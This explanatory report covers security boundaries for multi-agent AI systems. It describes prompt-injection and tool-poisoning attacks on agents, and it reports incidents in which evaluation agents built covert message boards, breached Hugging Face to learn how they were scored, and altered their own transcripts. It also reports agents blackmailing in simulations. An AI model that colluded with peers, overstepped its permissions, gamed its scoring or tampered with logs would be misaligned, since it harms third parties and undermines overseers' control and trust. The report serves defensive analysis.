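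Four of the flaws in the abandoned servers are high-severity. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. A hidden instruction on a web page can make the agent use this server to start any program on the developer's machine. The developer has approved only web browsing, but the software that runs the agent treats that approval as covering starting programs too. No attack is known. The maintainers archived the server in May 2025 and don't plan to fix the flaw.

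### Scans of tool servers and skills

OX Security, a software security vendor, analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 22% of the MCP servers OX flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (hostile text in a tool's description). Only 16% ran code immediately when installed or loaded. Among flagged skills, 26% contained hostile text and none ran code on installation. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would therefore miss much of what OX found.

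These percentages describe how suspicious components work, not how common they are. OX also reports that 44% of the flagged skills told agents to send data out. A legitimate skill for emailing reports must also send data out, so the figure depends on how well OX distinguished data theft from ordinary work.

Honest suppliers can also introduce vulnerabilities by mistake. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* used an automated, AI-supported tool to examine how about 300 official MCP servers checked their callers and passed commands to the systems behind them. It found vulnerabilities in three widely used projects, or about 1% of the servers. This is a minimum, since the tool may have missed other flaws. The flaw in the server for Apache Doris, a database system, was an SQL injection, an old weakness that parameterised queries fix.

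TrendAI, another security company, found 1,467 MCP servers exposed to the internet, at least three of which could reach patients' medical records, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *أبحاث أمنية تكشف عن 1467 خادماً يربط وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي ببيانات حساسة*. It also examined the code of more than 19,000 MCP servers, and nearly half included advice to store credentials as plain text or in insecure configuration files. Some users presumably ignore this advice, so the figure doesn't measure how many store credentials insecurely. Servers with a "verified" label had about as many security problems on average as those without one, so the label is little help in judging a server's security.

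Catalogues of tool servers may not filter much either. In an April 2026 study, OX submitted a test server to 11 MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it, as Xakep's *В MCP нашли критическую уязвимость, но в Anthropic называю ее «ожидаемым поведением»* (2026) reports. The server contained no real malware, so a malware scanner would have had nothing to detect. The result suggests that the nine marketplaces didn't look closely at what the server did, but some might still have rejected a harmful one.

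### A disagreement about who should check

The same OX study led to a dispute with Anthropic about where a boundary belongs. To start a tool server on a user's machine, the agent's software runs a command from its configuration. OX found that the official MCP development kits run whatever command the configuration contains. If the command doesn't start a tool server, the user sees an error, but only after the command has run.

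Anthropic replied that this was not a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve any change to the configuration file, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. This answer is reasonable for a developer who edits the file on a laptop, but less convincing when a web service lets strangers supply the command, as OX found in the application GPT Researcher. OX says it ran commands on six live services belonging to companies with paying customers.

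OX wants a single change to MCP that would protect everyone who builds on it, while Anthropic holds developers responsible for securing their own code. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the MCP revision released on July 28, 2026, leaves more of the enforcement to developers. The invoice company may therefore still receive requests that nobody has checked, even if it uses a standard protocol.

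### Hostile text from approved tools

In April 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated how a tool can become malicious after a user approves it. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts the attack. The user installs a server that offers a random fact of the day, alongside a genuine server for WhatsApp. The first server later changes its tool's description to include instructions for using WhatsApp. The agent reads the new description and sends the user's message history to the attacker's phone number through the genuine WhatsApp tool.

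The first component compromised was the random-facts server, which had no access to the messages. No boundary kept one tool's description from influencing how the agent used another tool. Asking the user to approve each tool didn't prevent this, because the user had good reason to approve WhatsApp.

Another attack didn't require the attacker to run a server. Context7, a popular MCP server that supplies coding agents with up-to-date documentation, let the maintainers of software libraries add rules for agents and delivered those rules without filtering them. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* describes how researchers at Noma Labs registered a library, added hostile rules and waited for a coding agent to ask about the library. The agent searched the test machine for files that often hold passwords and keys, sent their contents to the researchers,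 and then deleted local files as a supposed clean-up.

The Context7 server was genuine and its operator, Upstash, was honest. But an attacker could submit text through a public form, and it would reach the agent as guidance from a trusted supplier. Noma Labs reported the flaw on February 18, 2026, and five days later Upstash released a fix that sanitizes the rules and adds other safeguards. The server had been downloaded from npm more than 8 million times, but there is no evidence that anyone used the flaw in a real attack.

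### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

In 2025, attackers compromised Drift, a chatbot from the sales software company Salesloft, and used the access tokens it held to enter customers' accounts with other services. CyborgNinja1 says in *When AI Agents Trust Each Other* that the attack affected over 700 organisations and reached Salesforce, Google Workspace, Slack and cloud systems from Amazon and Microsoft. CyborgNinja1 is a pseudonymous developer promoting a security product, so this is weaker evidence than a report from one of the companies involved.

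The Drift compromise looks like a common-cause failure, because the 700 victims shared a supplier. The attackers stole tokens, and a service that accepts a token usually accepts it from whoever presents it, so they could act as Drift without persuading any agent of anything. This explanation is simpler than CyborgNinja1's, which is that the compromise spread because agents trust one another.

The boundaries that mattered were the limits on the tokens. A thief can do less damage with a token that gives access only to sales contacts than with one that opens every customer record. Tokens that expire quickly, or that work only from the supplier's own network, would also be harder to exploit. In the invoice system, a scanning service that needs to read new invoices should have a token that allows only that.

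### Mohiuddin's attacks across protocols

In October 2026, several outlets covered work by Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher. According to a French account, *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, six organisations had acknowledged vulnerabilities connected with MCP over the previous five months: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the security company Rapid7, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government. The account later mentions five organisations, so the count is uncertain.

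The attack starts with a minor agent, such as a translation agent, which often has weak safeguards or none. The attacker gives it a hostile instruction, which it passes to a second agent as ordinary work. A Russian report, *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, adds that the second agent may carry out a command from the first agent that it would have refused from the attacker.

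*Protocol Pivoting* (Mohiuddin, 2026), a preprint from May, defines protocol pivoting as a multi-step attack in which an adversary gets in through one protocol and exploits the trust between protocols to reach something available only through another. For example, an agent might receive a task through MCP and delegate part of it through A2A. If the message doesn't record who made the original request, the receiving agent can't tell that the request came from outside.

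The most serious flaw was in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases and other services. OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), a public vulnerability record that matches the press accounts, rates its severity at 8.0 out of 10. The toolbox sends web requests to a server chosen by the company using it, and the caller supplies the end of the address. A specially written ending could make that server redirect the toolbox to another address. The toolbox followed the redirect without checking where it led, so an outsider could use it to send requests to machines inside the company's network.

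This made the toolbox a confused deputy. IONIX's *CVE-2026-14540* identifies one possible target as the internal address from which a cloud provider issues credentials.

Google fixed the flaw in version 1.5.0, released on June 18, 2026. The new version can check a destination against lists of allowed and blocked addresses, and it will not start with an unsafe base address. OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026) describes another flaw in the toolbox that could leak the user's access token or, in some configurations, a service account's token with broader access. The Rapid7 flaw was much less serious, rated 2.7 out of 10, and the company fixed it in September.

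The score of 8.0 is weak evidence of how far an instruction can travel between agents, because an attacker who can reach the toolbox over the network can exploit the flaw without any agent. The score also includes no harm to systems beyond the toolbox, which is the kind an attack across several agents would cause.

Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. The description fits, since the attack begins with text that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Trail of Bits had already described a similar attack as a variant of prompt injection in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), but noted that it succeeded even when individual agents had strong defences against prompt injection or recognised the prompt as unsafe. A company that accepts Vervier's classification would still have to protect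 the handoffs between its agents.

Google's repair didn't require a new protocol or a better model. It added an address check, an ordinary precaution in web software.

A separate problem, losing the record of who made a request, also affected Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework for building agents. PointGuard AI's *Google ADK Lets Low-Trust Agents Influence Privileged Automation* describes how an instruction from an anonymous outside contributor can look like an internal message by the time it reaches an agent with more privileges. A fix is in place, and nobody has confirmed an attack on a live system. An address check would not help if such an instruction asked the privileged agent to change source code, because the agent might be allowed to do that.

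### Signatures, build records and inventories

Companies already have several ways to check outside software, including verifying the publisher's signature on a package, which can expose tampering on the way to the company. As with an approver's signature, this doesn't help if the attacker has stolen the key, and it doesn't protect against a malicious publisher. In OX's scan, 82% of the flagged MCP servers were malicious in the first version OX observed, so a valid signature on one of those would only show that the malicious publisher had signed it.

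A provenance record describes how a file was produced, including the source code and build system used. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework sets increasingly strict requirements for these records. The first level of its build track requires a record to exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key inaccessible to the build steps, which makes the record harder to forge.

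Suppose an attacker steals a maintainer's password and uploads a malicious package from a laptop. The attacker can't easily produce a record showing that the usual service built the package from the usual source code, so a company that requires such a record would reject it. But if the attacker adds malicious code to the source, the build service will produce a malicious package with a correct record.

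Both methods are harder to apply to a tool server that runs on its publisher's machines, because the company never receives the program. OX found that 67% of the MCP servers ran this way, so outsiders could not verify what code they were running. The company can still save a copy of each tool's description and block the tool if the text changes. This would catch the WhatsApp attack, but not a description that was malicious from the start.

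A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists what a system contains. When a flaw becomes public, the company can use the inventory to check quickly whether it is affected, but not to determine whether a component is safe. Many inventories would omit the abandoned servers that Glow Labs studied. Agents start these servers with npx, which downloads a package and runs it immediately, so they never appear in the project's list of dependencies. An inventory for the invoice system would also need to cover skills, remote tool servers, hosted agents and the tokens each supplier holds.

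None of these methods would have stopped the attack on Context7, where genuine software delivered hostile text. They also wouldn't stop a thief from using a stolen token. Against both, the company has to limit what each supplier can do and check the resulting action, as it does for its own agents. It also helps if the gate that checks actions uses as few outside packages as possible, preferably none that the agents use.

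### The attacks nobody reports

Only the Drift theft involved known victims. Researchers found most of the other weaknesses before anyone is known to have exploited them. Many of these researchers work for companies that sell protection, which gives them a reason to publicise alarming results, though suppliers confirmed several of their findings by releasing fixes. A vulnerability that works in a demonstration may also be hard to exploit against a real company.

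The public record of incidents with victims has a different bias, toward attacks that succeeded. Companies often have to announce the loss of customer records. But if a company's gate refuses a strange payment, the company may never find out that a supplier's tool was behind it, and even if it investigates, it has little reason to publish the result.

When stopped attacks go unreported, the claim that a system is only as secure as its weakest component looks stronger than it is. Suppose 1,000 companies install the same malicious tool, and a second check stops the attack at 990 of them. If only the other ten report what happened, every published account will describe a single bad component that led to a loss. A reader might conclude that one bad component is always enough to cause a loss, when it was enough at only 1% of the companies.

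## Agents as insiders: incidents and tests

Companies have long had to protect themselves against their own staff. They give each employee only the access the job needs (least privilege) and split sensitive tasks so that nobody can complete one alone (separation of duties). They require two people to approve the most dangerous actions (the two-person rule). They also log what employees do and promptly close the accounts of anyone who leaves or comes under suspicion.

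An agent with valid credentials is in much the same position as an employee, so it seems natural to reuse these controls for agents. An incident in July 2026 shows how well they carry over. It is far better documented than most supply-chain attacks because the agents' owner, the victim and a team of outside investigators all published accounts.

### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software using ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit known flaws in programs. Each agent ran in its own sandbox with no direct internet access. OpenAI turned off some of the safeguards used in its customers' models so that it could measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents later involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

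Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI's agents weren't supposed to communicate with each other, but their sandboxes all got software packages from one internal server, and the agents found that they could leave messages there. This began in May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking for a file it couldn't find. The shared credential OpenAI had given the agents for installing packages was enough to build a message board without exploiting any flaw.

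On July 5, OpenAI discovered that somebody had gained administrator control of the server. It took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and set up a new server. It resumed the tests on July 7, and by the next day agents had started another board there. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied this period for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main board by July 13 and posted over 70,000 messages and files.

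On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%, and about 700 joined in total. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

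Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13. When it announced the intrusion three days later in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it still didn't know which model had carried it out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer asking about its own data. Willison points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

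OpenAI had tried to control each agent's route to the internet, but every agent could write to the same server, which also let them pass information to each other. Once they shared the server, hundreds of agents could use what one discovered. The danger then depended on the most successful agent rather than a typical one.

Still, the incident doesn't fit the weakest-component claim neatly, because the attack also needed flaws in the package server, credentials that strangers had left exposed, and flaws at Hugging Face. If any of these had been missing, the agents would have needed another way in, though with hundreds of them searching, they might well have found one.

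It's also hard to tell how much the agents influenced each other. Nearly all the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined came from agents that had used the board, although most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never appeared on it. The researchers had no comparison group of agents given the same impossible tasks without the board, so they couldn't measure how many would have attacked Hugging Face on their own.

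### Where the accounts disagree

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. In a later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face similarly inferred that the agents expected to find the benchmark's reference solutions on its platform.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Many could already produce the right answer by illegitimate means, but they expected a second check on how they had obtained it. Hundreds of agents attacked another company largely to get past this second check, which OpenAI wasn't running.

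The two explanations overlap. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. An AI model made these classifications, and the investigators didn't have time to check them closely. If the classifications are roughly right, locking away the solutions would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

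The accounts also differ on whether agents altered records of their actions. OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered records in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Every case they found was a small, obvious test, though they couldn't rule out subtler ones. The findings could both be true if the transcripts and the monitoring logs came from different places, but neither account establishes that.

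The August reports also revealed earlier warnings. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Staff traced it to agents using the package server as a message board, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this and other signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

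Wijk and colleagues couldn't assess that response because their agreement with OpenAI excluded it. They spent six days at the company. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although they say any redactions important to their conclusions are marked. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens.

### Least privilege

Limiting access works on both agents and people because neither can misuse a permission they don't have. It may even be easier with agents, since a company can issue an agent a new credential for each task without inconveniencing anyone.

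But the permission to install packages was also enough to leave messages. A list of what each agent can access would have included the package server, which looks harmless. The company also needs to check which places one agent can write to and another can read. In the invoice system, a designer might forbid messages between the reader and the payer but still let both write to the shared memory.

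Shared credentials make this worse because they hide who did what. After the July 5 discovery, OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new agents, but this didn't prevent the second message board. Removing a credential closes a channel only if the agents have no other way to write to it.

### Separation of duties and the two-person rule

Both of these controls assume that recruiting an accomplice is difficult. A clerk who wants to pay a false invoice must find a colleague with the right access and risk being reported. This difficulty may almost disappear among agents that share a model and a goal. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that called the activity malicious and did not take part.

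People also hold back because they could lose their jobs or go to prison. The agents on the board often volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, to get information for the others. Some believed they were already disqualified and had little to lose, so the threat of failure did little to deter them.

The agents developed their own approval rules, with holds, vetoes and named owners. These sometimes worked. When one agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data, it first asked the board for consent, and ethical objections stopped the plan. In another case, an agent announced a risky action, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. Even more careful rules would have lacked authority, because every approver was an agent and no principal had delegated the decision to any of them.

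Two copies of one model don't count as two independent people, because a common cause can make both fail, as the earlier calculations showed. The investigation itself provides an example. One agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that summarised this for the investigators didn't make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first summary might have overstated the problem, since the attacking agent had approval from the board.

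This is one anecdote, and most of the attackers ran on a different model from the reviewers. Better instructions also improved the reviews somewhat. But the anecdote suggests that the company should give a second reviewer a different model and its own evidence, and also keep it from reading the first agent's justification.

### Why more guards can mean less security

Adding approvers may not make a system more secure. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites can reduce security, partly because an added guard may be the insider. Suppose one guard in a hundred would help a thief, and any guard can open the door alone. Going from five guards to twenty raises the chance of having at least one such guard from 5% to 18%.

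The same applies to agents if each new reviewer receives the payment credential to do its job, but not if reviewers can only refuse payments, since the worst a new one can do then is block legitimate payments.

Sagan also warned that guards may slacken because they expect their colleagues to catch what they miss. Nothing in the July incident shows that models do this. But an approval rule that treats silence as consent, like the 40-second veto, has the same weakness even if no approver slackens. Requiring a positive signature from each approver avoids it.

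Sagan's remaining concern was that people who feel better protected take greater risks. OpenAI ran its models without the usual safeguards in an environment that it considered isolated. It had a good reason, since safeguards would have hidden what the models could do, but this left the isolation as the only protection. OpenAI now recommends several overlapping, independent controls, which meets Sagan's objection only if the controls don't share a server, a credential or an administrator.

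### Logging

Logs are as useful with agents as with people, and companies can record much more of what an agent does. Hugging Face used AI models to reconstruct the attack from over 17,000 logged events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

The log has to be kept where the agents can't alter it, because at least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed interest in altering their transcripts. It should also cover the whole group, because in the finance-team experiment described earlier, the agent's own log didn't mention the teammates who had influenced that agent.

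Logs are also useful only if someone acts on them. The June 27 alert led staff to the message board, but the run continued. OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and says the current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though it tuned that system after it knew what to look for. OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, which may matter more than the expanded monitoring.

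### Withdrawing access

Hugging Face mostly ended the threat by withdrawing the agents' access, as a company does when it closes a departing employee's account. One agent told the board that its credential was now invalid, and others reported that they could no longer get in. The attack had already slowed by then, because many of the agents had stopped running on July 12 for reasons the investigators couldn't determine.

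OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on July 5, but three days later new agents running the same kind of test were communicating again. On July 19, agents running on another model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access. The next day, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

Dismissing an agent therefore has to include cleaning up the accounts, files and keys it leaves behind. The response also has to be fast. A review the following Monday would have been too late at Hugging Face, where the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

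### Other tests that went out of bounds

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

The evaluations were misconfigured, so these breaches show what can happen when a mistake leaves a route from an attack exercise to real targets. They don't show how often an agent would break out of a correctly configured test. We also can't calculate a rate from the three organisations, because there is no total to compare them with.

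The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of its cyber tests. All 19 occurred in 10 of the runs, or 8%. The 95% interval for that rate is roughly 4% to 14% if the runs were independent, but runs that share models and tasks may not be. Counting actions also treats a minor overstep the same as a serious one. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later said the institute's incident was separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

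All of these agents were taking cyber tests, where the assignment is to attack something. An agent permitted to attack one machine only has to change targets to attack another, whereas an agent that processes invoices would have to start attacking when its task involves no attacks at all. The 8% rate therefore can't be applied to office work.

After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. Adding the safeguards from its commercial products, which consist of instructions and software, reduced the rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't give the underlying rates. Even a large reduction may not be enough when thousands of agents are running. If half of 20,000 agents would misbehave without safeguards, a hundredfold reduction still leaves 100 that do, and one of them could post its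 discovery for the others.

This test is a more realistic successor to Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which put 16 models from several companies into simulated firms. In its best-known scenario, an agent learned from company email that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. Anthropic deliberately left the agent few other ways to avoid replacement, and the models are now more than a year old, so the figure is mainly of historical interest. The study did show that an agent could act against its own company without an outside attacker. The July agents needed much less provocation, since nobody threatened to replace them and they only had tasks they couldn't complete.

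### Which boundary addresses which insider

The same forbidden action in a log might have three different causes, each with a different remedy. An outsider may be steering the agent, the agent may be pursuing its own task beyond its permission, or it may be copying its peers.

When an outsider steers the agent, as with the doctored invoice, the useful boundary is between the outsider's text and the company's authority. The data labels and record checks described earlier belong at that boundary. They would have done little against the July agents, because no outsider had given those agents the idea of attacking Hugging Face.

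When an agent might overstep in pursuit of its task, the boundary has to limit what it can do. A tool gate or network control should block any action the task doesn't authorise, however good the agent's reasons. An employee of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A filter that looks for malicious intent might miss such an agent, but a permission check doesn't depend on intent. Giving the agent an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible should also help, because breaking a rule is then not its only way to succeed.

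To keep agents from copying one another, the company needs a boundary between them. Besides having its approvers vote blind, it can give each agent separate storage and close channels that the work doesn't require. As Laurmaa recommends, it can also watch for several agents abandoning the same restriction within a short time, even if each message looks harmless.

The causes can overlap in a single agent. Laurmaa quotes a message from the July incident in which an agent acknowledged that an action was out of scope, then added "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The agent had both an impossible task as a motive and its peers as an example, and the message doesn't show which was decisive. Separating the agents might have removed the example, but a lone agent with the same task could still have tried the action. A company that can't identify the cause should start with the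 gate around the action, which doesn't require knowing the cause, and then close the channels through which the next agent would learn what the last one found.

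## Where official guidance and security engineers draw the boundaries

Every check adds expense, takes time or reduces flexibility, so the invoice company has to choose where to put its checks. Official guidance and security engineers propose four places: around every agent, around each organisation's agents as a group, wherever exposure to outside data or the level of authority changes, and at the tool where an action takes effect. Most official documents recommend more than one of these. Each rests on different reasoning and misses a different kind of compromise.

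### Around every agent

Companies used to guard the edge of their network and trust whatever was inside, so an attacker who got in could often move around freely. Under the zero trust approach in *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2020, nobody gets access merely for being on the company's network. A policy decision point decides whether to grant access, and an enforcement point in front of the resource applies the decision.

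The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners apply this to agents in their May 2026 guidance. They want developers to give each agent its own cryptographic keys, keep a registry of agents, and refuse any key that isn't in the registry. Agents would prove their identity on every call to another agent or service, with fresh proof before each privileged call, and a central service would approve or deny each request. In the invoice system, the reader couldn't reach the payment tool by posing as the payer. The company could also withdraw one agent's key without stopping the other three.

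NIST is still developing its guidance on agent identity and authorization. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly ask questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from February, including how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. After more than 600 responses, Booth (2026) set out ten principles in October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, each agent needs an identity separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

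The company needs a rule for every link it allows between agents, and somebody has to update the rules when the work changes. The number of possible links grows quickly with the number of agents. Four agents that can all message each other have 12 one-way links, and twenty have 380. All the agents also depend on the central decision service, so a fault there could stop every payment.

Identity checks don't stop a reader agent that has been fooled, because it signs its false summary with its own genuine key. They also fail when an attacker steals the key used to sign credentials. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes one such attack, which NIST cites in its guidance on access tokens. Foreign actors used a stolen signing key to forge tokens for government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

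That attack was real, but it involved email accounts, not agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners support their advice with five invented scenarios and no trials. They also recommend OWASP's list of agent risks, which cites named incidents for only some of its entries. The case for guarding every agent therefore rests mainly on experience with ordinary software. That experience is a good basis for the advice on keys and permissions, since a stolen key works the same way whether a person or an agent held it.

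It is a weaker basis for another recommendation in the same guidance, that redundant agents should validate each other's outputs. The guidance doesn't recommend running these agents on different models, although models often make the same mistakes. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that newer US guidance is more careful on a related point, warning developers against relying solely on AI systems to monitor the models they are testing.

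### Around each organisation's agents

An organisation can inspect, change and switch off its own agents, but usually not anyone else's. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, use this limit to sort multi-agent systems into three tiers.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can trust them based on where they came from. Under federated governance, several organisations each run their own agents but accept common rules, which they negotiate themselves or receive from a mediator. In open environments, participants may adopt shared standards voluntarily, but no common rules bind them, so an organisation has to verify and contain every interaction with an unknown agent.

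The tier depends on whichever pair of interacting agents shares the least governance, so a single outside agent can move a whole system out of singular governance. This can happen without the invoice company changing anything, so the company might not notice. If a supplier starts using an agent to send invoices and answer the reader's questions, the company no longer controls every agent in the process.

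Reid and colleagues argue that an organisation is less able to apply controls at each successive tier. The table shows what their definitions imply for four controls.

| Control | One governing organisation | Several under agreed rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing models and instructions | For every agent | For its own agents, with any limits on others set by the rules | For its own agents only |
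| Requiring a fixed message format | It can impose one | It needs the others to agree | It can only reject messages that don't fit |
| Reading the full record of a task | It can log every step | It sees what the rules oblige others to share | It sees its own side and what it receives |
| Shutting down a misbehaving agent | It can stop any agent | It can stop its own and ask others to act | It can stop its own and refuse contact with others |

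The fixed message format is a significant loss. Reid and colleagues rate it among the most effective controls inside an organisation, because errors and hidden instructions can spread through free text in many ways. The invoice company can make its reader fill in a form with an order number and an amount, but it can't require that of a stranger's agent.

Guarding the border is attractive because an organisation usually has fewer external links than internal ones, and because its border matches its legal responsibilities. Booth and colleagues also limit NIST's first project to agents within enterprises, leaving agents from untrusted outside sources for later. But Reid and colleagues don't suggest guarding only the border, and most of the controls they describe for a single organisation apply between its own agents.

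Checks at a boundary don't prevent problems that start inside it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to OpenAI, so a boundary around all of OpenAI's agents could not have kept them from coordinating, though it might have stopped them from getting out. The doctored invoice comes from outside, but it crosses the boundary as ordinary business mail, and a company that refused all outside mail couldn't pay its suppliers.

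The tiers come from published research and consultations with firms. They sort systems by who can act, and nobody has measured how much the risk rises from one tier to the next.

### Where exposure or authority changes

The reader and checker agents belong to the same company, but only the reader has to open mail from strangers. Placing a boundary between them follows the rule in David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text it reads. The post is based on expert judgement about current models.

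FINOS's *Multi-Agent Trust Boundary Violations*, an entry in a risk catalogue for financial firms, warns that a low-risk agent can mislead one with greater privileges. In one of its scenarios, a compromised fraud-detection agent gives false clearances to the agent that processes payments. FINOS cites no incidents or tests. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend separate roles for agents that read, agents that coordinate and agents that act.

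Meta published the Agents Rule of Two in 2025. As SC Media describes it, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, has access to sensitive systems, and can change something outside itself. An agent with all three can use the company's access to carry out a stranger's instruction, even if every other component works correctly. Meta allows all three if a person supervises the agent.

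Counting each agent's properties separately can give the wrong answer in a multi-agent system. The reader processes untrusted input but has little access. The checker can see sensitive records, and the payer holds a sensitive credential and moves money. Counted separately, no agent has all three properties. But if the reader's summary is passed along as free text, the stranger's words reach the payer, which then has all three. The company therefore has to treat a message as untrusted input if any part of it came from outside.

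To keep the payer at two, the company could let the reader pass on only an order number and an amount, and have ordinary code check both against its purchase orders. An invoice could still contain the wrong order number, but the form the reader fills in would have no field for an account number or an instruction.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build agents on a similar principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the design should make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action.

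- An action selector lets the model choose from a fixed menu of actions, but never shows it the results.
- With plan-then-execute, the agent settles its list of tool calls before it opens any outside document.
- With map-reduce, a separate model call handles each document and returns a narrow answer, such as whether an invoice matches an order. A doctored invoice then can't influence how the system reads the others.
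- The dual-LLM pattern gives the tools to one model and the outside text to another.
- With code-then-execute, a model writes a program for the whole task in advance, as in CaMeL.
- Context minimisation removes text from the model's context once later steps don't need it.

Several of these patterns protect the list of actions better than the details of each action. Under plan-then-execute, for example, hidden text can't add a second payment to the plan, but it may still change the amount of the first.

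In the SC Media article, an author from the security company Sophos objects that the agents people most want need all three properties, because people want an agent to read their data, understand outside material and act on it. The author adds that pilot projects have failed because the agents were too restricted to be useful, and that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern. The author recommends other protections that companies can install sooner, some of which Sophos uses itself.

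How much this objection matters depends on the work. An agent that negotiates contracts by email has to follow the supplier's arguments, which won't fit into two fields on a form. Paying invoices is easier to restrict because the company already knows what it ordered and where to send the money, so it needs very little information from the sender.

When work can't be restricted, designers often require human approval. If the company receives 400 invoices a day, a person spending two minutes on each would need more than 13 hours. Reviewing only the 5% with new accounts or unusual amounts takes 40 minutes. In *Back to the Future*, a post for NIST, Fisher (2026) warns against relying too heavily on such approvals. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, the concern is that people who see constant requests start approving them by reflex. One alternative in Fisher's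 post is a "flight plan", in which a person approves a range of actions in advance and the system stops the agent if it leaves that range.

The CaMeL tests described earlier give some experimental support for placing a boundary by exposure, though the system completed fewer tasks with that protection. But such a boundary doesn't protect against a compromise on the trusted side. An attacker who steals the approver's key doesn't need to get any outside text into the system.

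### At the tool

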